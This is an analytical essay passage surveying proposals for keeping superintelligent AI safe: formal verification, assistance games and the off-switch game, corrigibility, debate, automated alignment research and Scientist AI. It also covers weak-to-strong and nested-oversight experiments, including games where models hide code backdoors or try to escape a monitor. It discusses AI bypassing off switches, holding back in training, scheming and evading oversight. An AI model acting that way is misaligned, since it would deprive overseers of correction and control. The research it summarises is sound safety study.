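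The whole project took a few weeks, far less than the 20 person-years spent on the seL4 kernel, though the two aren't directly comparable because the seL4 proof establishes much more about its program. Claude's proofs are also much longer. OpenNET gives about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction, and the ratio per line of C would be higher still, since one line of C usually becomes several instructions. The length matters little when machines both write and check the proofs. Claude could not prove every target, and in some cases it had to patch a library before it could prove anything about it. It also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

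A related experiment in the same project shows the limits of proof more clearly. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the programming language Python and proved that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. No proof could show that this description matched the Python people actually use, so the team had to test it by comparing the two on 1.7 million random programs. They agreed in 99.95 percent of cases, and the exceptions were known oddities.

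In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports similar success with a proof about a complete program for x86, a processor family used much more widely than RISC-V. But making proofs easier to produce leaves the harder part of the work undone. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who verify software professionally, write in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. The proposals for AI are also weakest in these areas.

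### Two proposals for advanced AI

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro say people should build AGI only in forms that provably meet requirements set by humans, which they call the only path to guaranteed control. Their approach doesn't require anyone to understand how the AI system thinks, because in their view its computations are dangerous only if they lead to harmful actions. People could set precise limits on the system's actions and require each recommendation to come with a proof that it stays within them. The AI would find the proof, which is the hard part, and a small program would check it.

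They also hope to replace some neural networks with code that people can verify. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a tool that worked out the algorithm a network had learned for adding numbers and wrote it in Python. The researchers then proved that the algorithm adds any two numbers correctly. Tegmark calls this a toy example. It is unclear whether a large language model's abilities correspond to any algorithm short enough to extract this way.

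*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a broader family of approaches with three components:

- a *world model*, which describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a *verifier*, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

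The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of a violation rather than absolute. The world model can be incomplete, but it has to include every future effect that is relevant to the specification. Where the modellers are unsure, they should err on the side of caution if possible. For example, if they don't know exactly how far a car travels while braking, they can let the distance be anything from 20 to 60 metres and require a proof that works for all of these distances.

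The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on the world model. If the verifier proves that the probability of a violation is at most ε in every world it considers, and δ is the probability that the real world is not among them, then the probability of a violation in reality is at most ε + δ. If ε is one in a billion and δ is one in a hundred, the bound is about one in a hundred, and proving a smaller ε would barely lower it. The bound does not cover harm that the specification leaves out.

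### From a memory error to serious harm

Buffer overflows are easy to rule out because the specification takes one line and programmers agree on what it means. An AI agent might keep a hospital stocked with medicines by reading its records, writing to suppliers and placing orders. The agent's developers would want to prove that its actions never seriously harm anyone.

Nobody knows how to write that specification. If the agent orders the last of a scarce drug, the hospital's own patients benefit, but patients elsewhere may die. A rule against any choice that leads to a death might forbid both placing the order and not placing it. Ammann suggests that a specification could limit the probability of a harmful outcome compared with what would happen if the system did nothing. This helps in some cases, but if the agent is the hospital's only means of getting medicines, doing nothing would be a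 disaster, so an agent that ignored half the hospital's needs would still pass. The developers would also have to say what counts as serious, how far into the future to look and how much risk is acceptable. Ammann's plan treats whose preferences should settle these matters as an open problem.

The model is just as difficult to build. Engineers designed memory to follow a few simple rules, and anyone can test a chip against them. A model for the hospital agent would have to predict how pharmacists respond to its messages, what suppliers do when stocks run low and how each drug affects each patient. Researchers have partial models of some of these things, but none that anyone could trust in every situation the agent might create. A superintelligence makes the problem worse, because it might act in ways nobody has tried before, and the modellers would have no data on the results.

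An AI system might well find the proof if somebody supplied both the specification and the model, but without them there is nothing to prove.

Developers can still prove narrower statements. If every order must pass through a small verified program, developers can guarantee that the agent never buys from an unapproved supplier or spends more than a fixed amount per day. Such limits are useful, and engineers know how to build them. But an agent that obeyed them could still order the wrong drug, or write a message that persuades a doctor to use it. A list of forbidden actions protects people only from the dangers its writers thought of, and a superintelligence would be better than those writers at finding others.

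### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson makes the best-known case against these proposals. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, he argues that physics, chemistry and biology don't have anything like the complete sets of symbolic rules a proof would need. Even with such rules, he adds, it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about the world's initial state. Engineers have known about these limits for decades, and he finds it puzzling that leading advocates of verification mostly dismiss them.

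Omohundro replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that developers can design systems to be verifiable, much as Melo and colleagues propose. He also expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, which would open "the floodgates" to safety applications. That forecast was right, since AI has now solved famous open problems in mathematics. But neither point answers Dickson's objection that rules and data are missing. A developer can redesign the software and some of the machinery around it, but not the people and other living things it might harm. Another commenter, who strongly supports programs that carry their own proofs, still found the proposals Dickson criticises "wildly unrealistic."

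*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* offers a better reply, which is that a cautious model doesn't need complete rules as long as it includes everything that might happen. But this caution makes a provably safe system less useful, because the less people understand about the world, the less the system is allowed to do. For example, if the modellers know little about how people will react to a message, the model has to allow for terrible reactions, and the verifier will then reject nearly every message.

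Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher quoted in Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020), raises the more basic doubt that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. This would hardly matter for an ordinary machine, but it might for a superintelligence that made the discoveries itself. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits are fundamental, partly because a system checking the meaning of its own output must solve an NP-complete problem, even in simplified versions of the task. No known algorithm quickly solves every large case of such a problem. Young's objection is weaker, because many cases that come up in practice are easy. The seL4 developers rely on Z3, an automatic tool that routinely solves problems of this kind.

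The software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds agrees with Dickson about biology. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that one kind of proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He likes using AI to write verified software, but denies that this can replace work on AI safety. He argues that developers who offered verified tools *instead of* general AI would lose to competitors. That objection assumes that unverified general AI stays legal. Tegmark wants governments to outlaw AGI without quantitative safety bounds, just as they ban the sale of drugs that lack them, so that nobody could legally compete by skipping the proof. If Dickson is right, Tegmark's rule would in effect halt AGI development for a long time.

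### What became of Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas. Innovate UK KTN's *Safeguarded AI* describes the original aim as building a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. It was meant to provide guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, hoped that a demonstration would help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers.

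The programme has since dropped that goal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he cancelled the part that would have developed specialised AI for the task because ordinary models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work to software tools for modelling and proof. It also cancelled a planned round of applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann, who took over as director, says another reason for the change was that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

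ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now lists eight new projects that share £22 million, ranging from the containment of AI agents to the code on millions of Android phones. The programme, due to end in late 2027, no longer aims to show that a gatekeeper can work. Its leaders changed course because of the pace of AI and the state of politics, so the change is not evidence that a gatekeeper could never work.

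Ammann also concedes that, although the programme tries to use AI agents without blindly trusting them, how much they can contribute still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. As machines produce more of the proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to read and judge. An unaligned system that helped write those could do damage that no proof checker would detect.

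### Trusting a successor

A further difficulty arises if AI systems build their own successors. Suppose a system acts only when it has proved, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. It considers building a more capable successor that follows the same rule. It can't examine the successor's future actions one by one, since it isn't clever enough to predict them, so it has to reason in general terms:

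1. The successor will act only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, the action is safe.
3. Therefore everything the successor does will be safe.

The original system needs to prove the second step in T, but Löb's theorem, from 1955, prevents this. According to the theorem, if T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true", then T can prove S. So if T could prove the second step for every action, it could prove that every action is safe, including poisoning a reservoir, and its proofs would be worthless. A system that reasons in a sensible T therefore can't use this argument to approve a successor that reasons in the same T. Yudkowsky and his colleague Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

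One partial answer is to give the first system a stronger theory, T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true. It can then approve a successor that uses T, but that successor can only approve one that uses a weaker theory. A system that starts with a hundred such assumptions can begin a chain of a hundred successors, each able to prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this decline, but acknowledged that they had only partly solved the underlying problem.

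In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues replaced proof with probability. Their algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and, in the long run, learns to trust its own later judgements. It is far too slow to use. An AI system that trusts its successor's beliefs also still has to establish what the successor will try to do.

Engineers could also avoid the obstacle by having people, rather than the systems, decide what to trust. The seL4 developers assume that their logic is consistent. AI developers could likewise assume that one fixed checker is sound and require it to check the actions of every generation of systems, so that no system would have to prove its successor trustworthy. A system could also prove something about its successor directly, for example that the code contains no forbidden operation, without relying on the second step. The obstacle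 returns only if the systems may replace the checker with one of their own.

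## The methods that have been proposed and what they promise

Several research programmes claim at least the beginnings of a mechanism for controlling superintelligence, so Yampolskiy overstated his case when he told Hagens that he knew of no patent or paper that even claims one. Stuart Russell, for example, has argued since 2019 that a technique called assistance games could form the core of a solution (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, *AssistanceZero*, 2025). The more useful questions are what each proposal would guarantee, what it assumes, which systems researchers have tried it on and how its proponents think it could fail.

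### Yampolskiy's search

Yampolskiy's 2020 review, *On Controllability of AI*, is the best-known search of the literature for a solution to the control problem. It collects more than thirty published definitions of the problem, and they describe quite different problems. One requires only that AIs "will not do nasty things", and another requires that systems stay strictly under human control. A third requires a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence, which no design could provide because it depends on what everyone else builds.

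He sorts the methods into two groups. Capability control limits what a system can do, for instance by isolating it or adding an off switch. Motivational control is meant to produce a system that does not want to cause harm. He reports general agreement that capability control is at best a temporary measure, and most of the proposals below are aimed at motivation.

The review is of limited use as a search for methods because Yampolskiy considers only the hardest case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, and leaves easier ones to future work. He also asks for proof that the problem can be solved, which is a higher standard than a promising design. Neural networks learned to translate between languages without anyone first proving that they could.

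### Assistance games

Developers usually give an AI system an objective to pursue. In an assistance game, the system's objective is to help a person achieve their goals, but it doesn't know what these are and has to infer them from what the person does.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, showed why this might make a robot accept being switched off. The robot can carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

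Suppose the robot estimates a 60 percent chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human knows which case is true, waiting for the human to decide is worth 6, because the human allows the action when it is good and prevents it when it is bad. So the robot does best by waiting and leaving its off switch alone. A robot that was certain about the action's value would gain nothing by waiting.

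But people make mistakes, and the better the robot understands what they want, the less reason it has to let them correct it. If the human chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, so the robot should wait only if *e* is below 40 percent. If the robot has learned much more about the human and thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that the action is bad, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10*e*, so it should defer only if *e* is below 1 percent.

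Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a machine is sometimes right not to let a person switch it off. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the toddler an off switch. This is less comforting when the machine is a superintelligence, since any adult might be like a toddler in comparison. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, also find that a system will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

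Uncertainty is not always enough. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) studies what happens when the AI knows things the human doesn't. In its example, a human wants to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs the old or the new version of an operating system, and the AI knows which version its code was written for. Code that matches the computer's version is worth 3 on the old version and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old version, which is worth −5, while old code merely fails on the new version, which is worth −1.

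All four combinations are equally likely. If the AI always asks, the human should refuse on the old version and agree on the new one, for an average of 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The best policy for the human therefore has the AI bypass the off switch half the time, even though the AI in the game is perfectly aligned. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which telling the human more, or the AI less, makes the AI defer less often. The problem disappears if the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, but a superintelligence would probably know far more than it could explain.

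A more basic objection is that people may not have a utility function, a rule that puts a number on every outcome. *The Specification Trap* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty about which utility function someone has from uncertainty about whether they have one. If a person's values have no common scale, the machine is trying to estimate something that doesn't exist.

Researchers have tried assistance games only on small problems. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without being told what the house should look like. The assistant faced more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work. It learned from corrections. When a player broke one block of a wall that was too high, it removed the others. Players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human.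 Laidlaw and colleagues leave language models to future work and suggest that a second language model could judge whether the assistant had completed a written task. The assistant would then be only as safe as the judge and the task description.

The most recent version is even smaller. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) consider a robot that helps a human build one of two shapes out of four blocks. After two blocks, the shape the human wants requires the next block to go on the side, while the other shape allows it to go on the side or on top, so no move fits only the right shape. If an ordinary robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, the human can't stop it from building that one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes that the human is signaling which shape they want. Someone who wanted the other shape would have put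 the block on top, so a block on the side reveals the right one. They prove that this works whenever each goal has its own distinguishing action, but computing the best strategy is intractable in general.

### Corrigibility

A corrigible system lets people modify it or turn it off. Assistance games are meant to make a system corrigible through uncertainty, but other researchers have tried to design corrigibility directly.

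It is surprisingly hard to choose rewards that make a robot accept shutdown without seeking it. Suppose a robot expects a reward of 10 for fetching coffee. If the reward for shutdown is 0, it has a reason to disable its off switch. If the reward is 20, it has a reason to switch itself off at once. A designer can set the reward at exactly 10, but then the robot is indifferent to being shut down and has no reason to repair a broken switch. Researchers at MIRI and elsewhere studied this approach in 2015. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' summary, the robot is at best indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

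*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a more sophisticated version. The system predicts how much reward it would get if it could block a change to its goals without penalty, and it receives that amount if it accepts the change instead. It therefore gains nothing by resisting. The method has worked in two small grid simulations.

These designs specify which goal a system should have. MIRI calls this outer alignment and distinguishes it from inner alignment, which means getting a system to adopt that goal. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but they ended up liking sugar, which served that purpose only until people invented junk food. Similarly, training a system on a corrigible goal might produce one that accepts correction during training but aims at something else. MIRI considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem. Assistance games face this problem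 too, because their mathematics assumes a robot that already aims to help.

### Debate

People train current AI assistants partly by rating their answers, but this stops working when they can't tell whether an answer is good. Scalable oversight is meant to solve this problem. In the best-known version, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, one AI system defends an answer and another attacks it. They break the dispute into smaller and smaller claims until a human can judge the last one. Training rewards the winner. If lies are harder to defend than the truth, both systems should learn to be honest.

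The main difficulty with debate is the obfuscated argument, a long argument that contains a flaw neither debater can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) introduced a partial remedy, in which one system splits its claim into parts and the other only has to estimate how probable each part is.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler and stronger protocol. Suppose Alice, one of the AI systems, says that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the 99 papers on the subject support it, and names 66 that do. If she is wrong, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 do not. Even without knowing where the flaw is, her opponent Bob has about a one in four chance of finding a false claim by picking one of the 66 at random. Alice then has to defend the claim he picked in the same way.

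After three such rounds, a human judges a single claim, and the chance that Bob has caught Alice is roughly 1 in 64. Repeating the process about 300 times raises this to 99 percent. Checking everything would mean judging 99<sup>3</sup>, or 970,299, claims.

If Alice names only 50 papers, one mistake is enough to overturn her majority, and Bob's chance falls to 1 in 50. The protocol therefore lets him object that her argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses. Li and colleagues prove that, on every individual question, honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. The 2025 protocol guaranteed this only on average and under a weaker condition. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only returns answers.

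The restriction to arguments that aren't too sensitive matters a great deal for safety, because "None of these 1,000 components is dangerous" is false if even one component is dangerous, which makes it as sensitive as an argument can be. Alice would have to argue for it some other way. The theorem also assumes that the human judges the last claim correctly, and it doesn't establish whether training would produce debaters who play this well.

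Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else a developer would have to show. Their example is an AI agent that does research for an AI company in a data centre without an outside connection. It works for perhaps 12 hours, sends back a paper and is then reset. The developer would have to establish four things:

- training has taught the agent to debate about as well as it can;
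- good debating makes its answers correct except for a small fraction of errors;
- continued training keeps that fraction small while the agent is in use;
- errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

Nobody can yet establish all of these. A system might avoid certain strategies in training so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a robust way to rule this out a major gap. Human judges may also share biases that the debaters learn to exploit. A small error rate is reassuring only if the errors are unrelated, because an agent that chose to fail where its judges couldn't notice might combine a few errors into a serious attack. Buhl and colleagues therefore limit their argument to a system that is not extremely superhuman, and say that nobody can currently make a strong case for alignment on this basis.

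Researchers have tried debate with both humans and weak AI models as judges. The results are mixed, as the titles of two papers suggest: *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

### Automated alignment research

AI systems might be able to solve the problem if people can't do so in time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual plan. Researchers first confirm that a fairly weak AI agent is not scheming, that is, secretly pursuing an aim of its own. The agent then helps them align and assess a slightly stronger one, which helps with the next, and so on up to superintelligence. At each stage, the plan is supposed to give researchers a reliable estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming.

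Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that this could go catastrophically wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Much of the work involves judgements that people make badly, such as what a test on a weak model implies about a strong one. If people reward the research that convinces them, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones they can't see.

Combining the evidence is just as hard. Suppose ten tests each have a one in ten chance of missing a dangerous system. The chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion if the tests are independent, but it could be as high as one in ten if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption. AI systems that do research are especially likely to share assumptions if they had the same training, and their human colleagues may not notice.

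Scientists in other fields recover from such mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a medium called the aether, but they abandoned the idea after experiments and a better theory. But an alignment researcher who wrongly believes that a system is safe may not find out until it is in use. The plan also repeats this risk at every stage. If each assessment has a 2 percent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous agent, the chance of at least one such mistake in 20 independent stages is about 33 percent.

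In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude look for ways to train ten faults, such as deception and flattery, out of other models. Most of this work was on small models, though later runs included a model with 72 billion parameters. The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on tests the agents had never seen. They also beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, who, unlike the agents, could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

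Chen and colleagues chose faults that existing tests can measure, partly because Bowkis and colleagues had warned about research that people can't judge. Their success is good evidence that AI can do the measurable part of alignment research, but there was little doubt that this part could be checked. In an earlier experiment at Anthropic, AI agents researched how to use a weak model to supervise a strong one. This is closer to the real problem, but the weak model was only a stand-in for humans. The Decoder reported that the agents far outperformed two human researchers, though according to its headline the gains vanished in production.

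### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, suggests building a system that isn't an agent, because it is hard to give a superhuman agent the right goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One part produces theories that could explain the available data. The other answers questions by combining the theories' predictions, giving more weight to the more probable theories. Developers would train the system to explain the world rather than to please people or bring about results, so ideally it would have no goals for how people used its answers.

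It could also act as a guardrail for AI agents. Suppose an agent's plan has a 0.1 percent chance of causing serious harm under a theory with a probability of 90 percent, but a 50 percent chance under a rival theory with a probability of 10 percent. The weighted average is about 5 percent, so a guardrail with a limit of 1 percent would block the plan, even though the risk is below that limit under the more likely theory.

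Like the gatekeeper in guaranteed safe AI, this method depends on a definition of harm and on at least one theory that is close to the truth. The exact calculation is infeasible, so neural networks would have to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to become more accurate as computing power grows, which would make the system safer, whereas most other designs become more dangerous with more computing power.

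The proposal also depends on the system not becoming an agent. The system might develop goals by accident during training, or someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve an aim and then carrying out its answers. The 2025 paper is a research plan and does not report on a finished system. Bengio has since founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to pursue the plan.

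### The five proposals compared

| Proposal | What it would guarantee | Main assumptions | Tried on | Failure its proponents name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance games | The system benefits from letting people correct it | It aims to help, is unsure what people want, and people judge well enough | Building in Minecraft with human players; a four-block puzzle | A system with private information may bypass the off switch |
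| Corrigibility | The system gains nothing by resisting correction | Training instils the goal as designed | Small grid simulations | In early designs, indifference at best |
| Debate | Honest answers win, so errors are rare | Arguments aren't too sensitive, judges are reliable, and systems don't hold back in training | Language models, with human and AI judges | Rare errors may combine into serious harm |
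| Automated alignment research | A reliable estimate that the next system isn't scheming | The first agent isn't scheming, and people can judge its research | Language models with measurable faults | A convincing safety assessment with errors nobody notices |
| Scientist AI | Cautious estimates of harm from a system without goals | Its probabilities are accurate and training creates no hidden goals | A research plan as of 2025 | Agency may emerge, or people may add it |

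Some of the proposals could be combined. Debate could train the agents that do automated research, and a Scientist AI could check those agents' plans. But combining methods helps only if they fail for different reasons. Most of the five depend on training to produce the intended aims or probabilities, so several could fail together if training doesn't do this.

### What the developers say

The companies have been fairly open about not having a solution. When OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team in July 2023, it wrote, in a passage quoted by MIRI, "Currently, we don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI". It added that existing techniques rely on human supervision and would not scale to superintelligence. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher and gave itself four years to solve the core problems. It disbanded the team ten months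 after announcing it, following a wave of resignations. Leike, who had led the team, said the company had severely under-resourced the work.

OpenAI's position had changed little by November 2025. In *AI progress and recommendations*, it wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to robustly align and control them, and that this "requires more technical work."

Google DeepMind's April 2025 plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, combines training methods, including forms of scalable oversight, with monitoring and restrictions meant to limit the damage if a model is misaligned. The inclusion of these safeguards suggests that the company does not fully trust the training methods to prevent misalignment.

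Anthropic is enthusiastic about automated alignment research, but when it presented Chen and colleagues' results in August 2026, it wrote that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging." If the company can't reliably measure success, it may not know when it has found a method that works.

None of the companies claims in these statements to have a finished method for superintelligence. This is some evidence that they lack one, since they have a commercial interest in sounding confident. But they do not concede that the problem is unsolvable, and OpenAI set up its team because it expected to solve it.

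### Can alignment be solved once?

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues against assuming, as a demand for "the solution" does, that there is one problem to solve. It criticises MIRI for wanting to stop AI development until "the alignment problem has been solved."

Großmann's argument has three parts. Alignment has no fixed target, because people disagree about values and change their minds, partly under the influence of AI. Even with a fixed target, nobody can guarantee that a complex system will meet it in every situation. And even a perfectly aligned system could contribute to disaster once it interacts with people, institutions and other AI systems. For example, predictive policing software may send more officers to one district, where they record more crime, so the software sends even more officers. This can happen even if every record is accurate.

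The point about targets is strong against anyone who wants AI to serve "human values" in general, but weaker against MIRI, whose main concern is extinction. People who disagree about almost everything else can agree that they don't want an AI system to kill everyone. Großmann replies that nobody can identify all catastrophic risks in advance, which is true, but this is a problem of prediction, not conflicting values.

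The argument about guarantees relies partly on the undecidability theorems and similar results, and Großmann accepts that these don't rule out success in restricted cases. So "not solvable" in the title means that there is no general guarantee, which is a much weaker claim than Yampolskiy's.

Making one AI system safe does not necessarily make a group of them safe. A thousand trading agents that each obey their instructions may still cause a market crash together. A method that kept one superintelligence under its owner's control would also not limit what the owner used it for.

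Großmann concludes that AI safety is a continuing task, like public health, which needs monitoring and institutions that can adapt. This approach works for harms that people can notice and correct. If MIRI is right that the first serious failure of a superintelligence could leave nobody alive to adapt, the task would have to go well from the start.

Anyone who demands a method should therefore specify which system it must cover, which harms it must prevent, how often it may fail and how long it must work. The condition "solve alignment" leaves all of these open, so a halt that depended on it might never end, or might end whenever somebody declared the problem solved. The *Statement on Superintelligence* partly avoids this problem because it requires scientific consensus, which a well-supported system of continuing supervision could in principle produce.

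### What "no credible method" can mean

Researchers have proposed serious methods for keeping superintelligence safe. The proposals have precise mechanisms, some have proofs, and researchers have improved several of them in the past year. ControlAI's statement that no method exists is defensible only if a method must be finished to count.

The phrase could also mean that nobody has tested a method on a superintelligence. That is true because no superintelligence exists, and it would be true even if researchers had already found a method that works. How much it matters depends on whether tests on weaker systems can show how a method would perform on a superintelligence.

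In a LessWrong discussion of MIRI's *The Problem*, commenters disagreed about whether safety methods tested on weaker systems would work on superintelligence. One compared crash tests, which are informative because the cars people drive are nearly identical to the ones tested, with satellites, whose parts engineers can test in a vacuum chamber but not without gravity. Another argued that anyone who says superintelligence will be different has to say which difference would make a method fail. The most plausible candidate is that a system able to take over might hide its aims until it could succeed. A defender of MIRI's view replied that many things would change at once. If two dozen things change, and researchers see early signs of twelve and foresee another six, the remaining six could still be fatal.

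The literature best supports a third reading, that the proposed guarantees are real but each depends on conditions no one has shown to hold for a superintelligence. Debate needs reliable judges and systems that don't hold back in training, and assistance games need a machine that already aims to help. The methods' own proponents say that important conditions like these are unmet or unproven. This reading concerns only present knowledge, so it is compatible with both Yampolskiy's pessimism and Leike's view that the problem can be solved.

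The difference between a missing guarantee and a missing test also matters when deciding whether to halt development. Governments can't require a superintelligence to pass a test before anyone builds it. They could require evidence that a method's assumptions hold, and researchers can gather some of that evidence from weaker systems.

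## Experiments and incidents with existing AI systems

Because no superintelligence exists to test, researchers have a weaker supervisor, usually a smaller or older AI model, oversee a stronger model. They measure how often this works and use the trend to estimate what would happen if the gap in capability were much larger.

The estimate assumes that the weak model makes roughly the kinds of mistakes people would make in supervising a superintelligence, and that the trend continues far beyond the systems in the experiment. Real incidents are less artificial, since nobody told the systems to misbehave, but their causes are harder to work out.

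### Weak teachers and strong students

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from OpenAI's former superalignment team. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a strong model can learn a task well from a weak model's flawed answers. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small model on a task using correct answers, then let it label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
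2. Train a strong model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

Suppose the small model gets 60 percent of a test right, the strong model trained on its labels gets 75 percent, and the copy trained on correct answers gets 90 percent. Training on the weak labels has recovered half of the gap between 60 and 90 percent. A strong model that reproduced all the small model's answers, including its mistakes, would also score 60 percent and recover none of the gap.

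GPT-4, trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. Burns and colleagues had expected something like this because a strong model already has most of the capabilities it needs. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked, and the labels only need to train it to use that representation. When they changed the training to favour confident answers, the share of the gap recovered rose to nearly 80 percent.

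The method did particularly badly at predicting which of a chatbot's answers people would prefer, the task closest to alignment because developers use such predictions to train their assistants. No method worked in every setting, and Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training with human feedback may scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains part of the difficulty mathematically. Its bounds on the student's errors depend heavily on whether the teacher is accurate on new cases and confident only when it is likely to be right. The student also learns the teacher's mistakes if it trains too much on the teacher's labels.

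Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment is easier than the real problem in at least two ways. Little in GPT-4's training would have taught it to predict the errors of a much weaker model. A superhuman model could probably predict human errors very well, and training might teach it to give the answer a person would give instead of the correct one. GPT-4 was also trained on a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks, whereas nobody has written superhuman answers on which to train a future model.

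Burns and colleagues could calculate the 80 percent only because they had the correct answers. If a superintelligence works on problems that people can't solve, its supervisors won't have the correct answers, so they may not notice when the method stops working.

GPT-2 and GPT-4 are now far behind the best models, but researchers still use this set-up, for instance in Anthropic's earlier experiment with automated alignment research.

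### Guards and Houdinis

The strong model in OpenAI's experiment was not trying to deceive its teacher. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested supervision against an opponent. In each of their four games, a "Houdini" tries to defeat oversight and a "Guard" tries to prevent this:

- In Mafia, a secret killer tries to avoid exposure by five villagers, who discuss their suspicions and vote to eliminate someone.
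- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and a judge who can't see the source text picks a winner.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a program and the Guard inspects the code.
- In Wargames, an AI system at a fictional company tries to escape, a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates what happens.

Engels and colleagues drew the players from 14 language models and rated each model separately in the two roles, using the Elo scale from chess. If the Houdini's rating is *d* points higher than the Guard's, the Guard's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10<sup>*d*/400</sup>). A Guard rated 400 points lower therefore wins about 9 percent of the time. They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

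In three of the four games, extra ability helped the Guard more than the Houdini. In Debate, for example, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no more successful against them. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gained more from ability than Guards did, mainly because stronger Houdinis more often produced a hidden flaw that worked, though the flaws were no harder for Guards to spot.

If the gap is too large for one Guard, a developer could have a trusted model check a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a model stronger still. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight and calculate how many steps give the best chance of success.

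Suppose the target system is 500 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability but only 300 points ahead in the game, and each point of general ability adds one point in the game for both roles. A Houdini with the same general ability as the Guard would then be 200 points behind it in the game, so the game favours the Guard.

- **One step.** The Guard faces the target directly, 300 points behind, and wins 15 percent of the time.
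- **Two steps.** The Guard first faces a model that is 250 points ahead in general ability, and therefore 50 points ahead in the game. It wins 43 percent of the time. That model then becomes the Guard and faces the target, which is also 50 points ahead of it, so it too wins 43 percent of the time. Both have to win, and the chance of that is about 18 percent.
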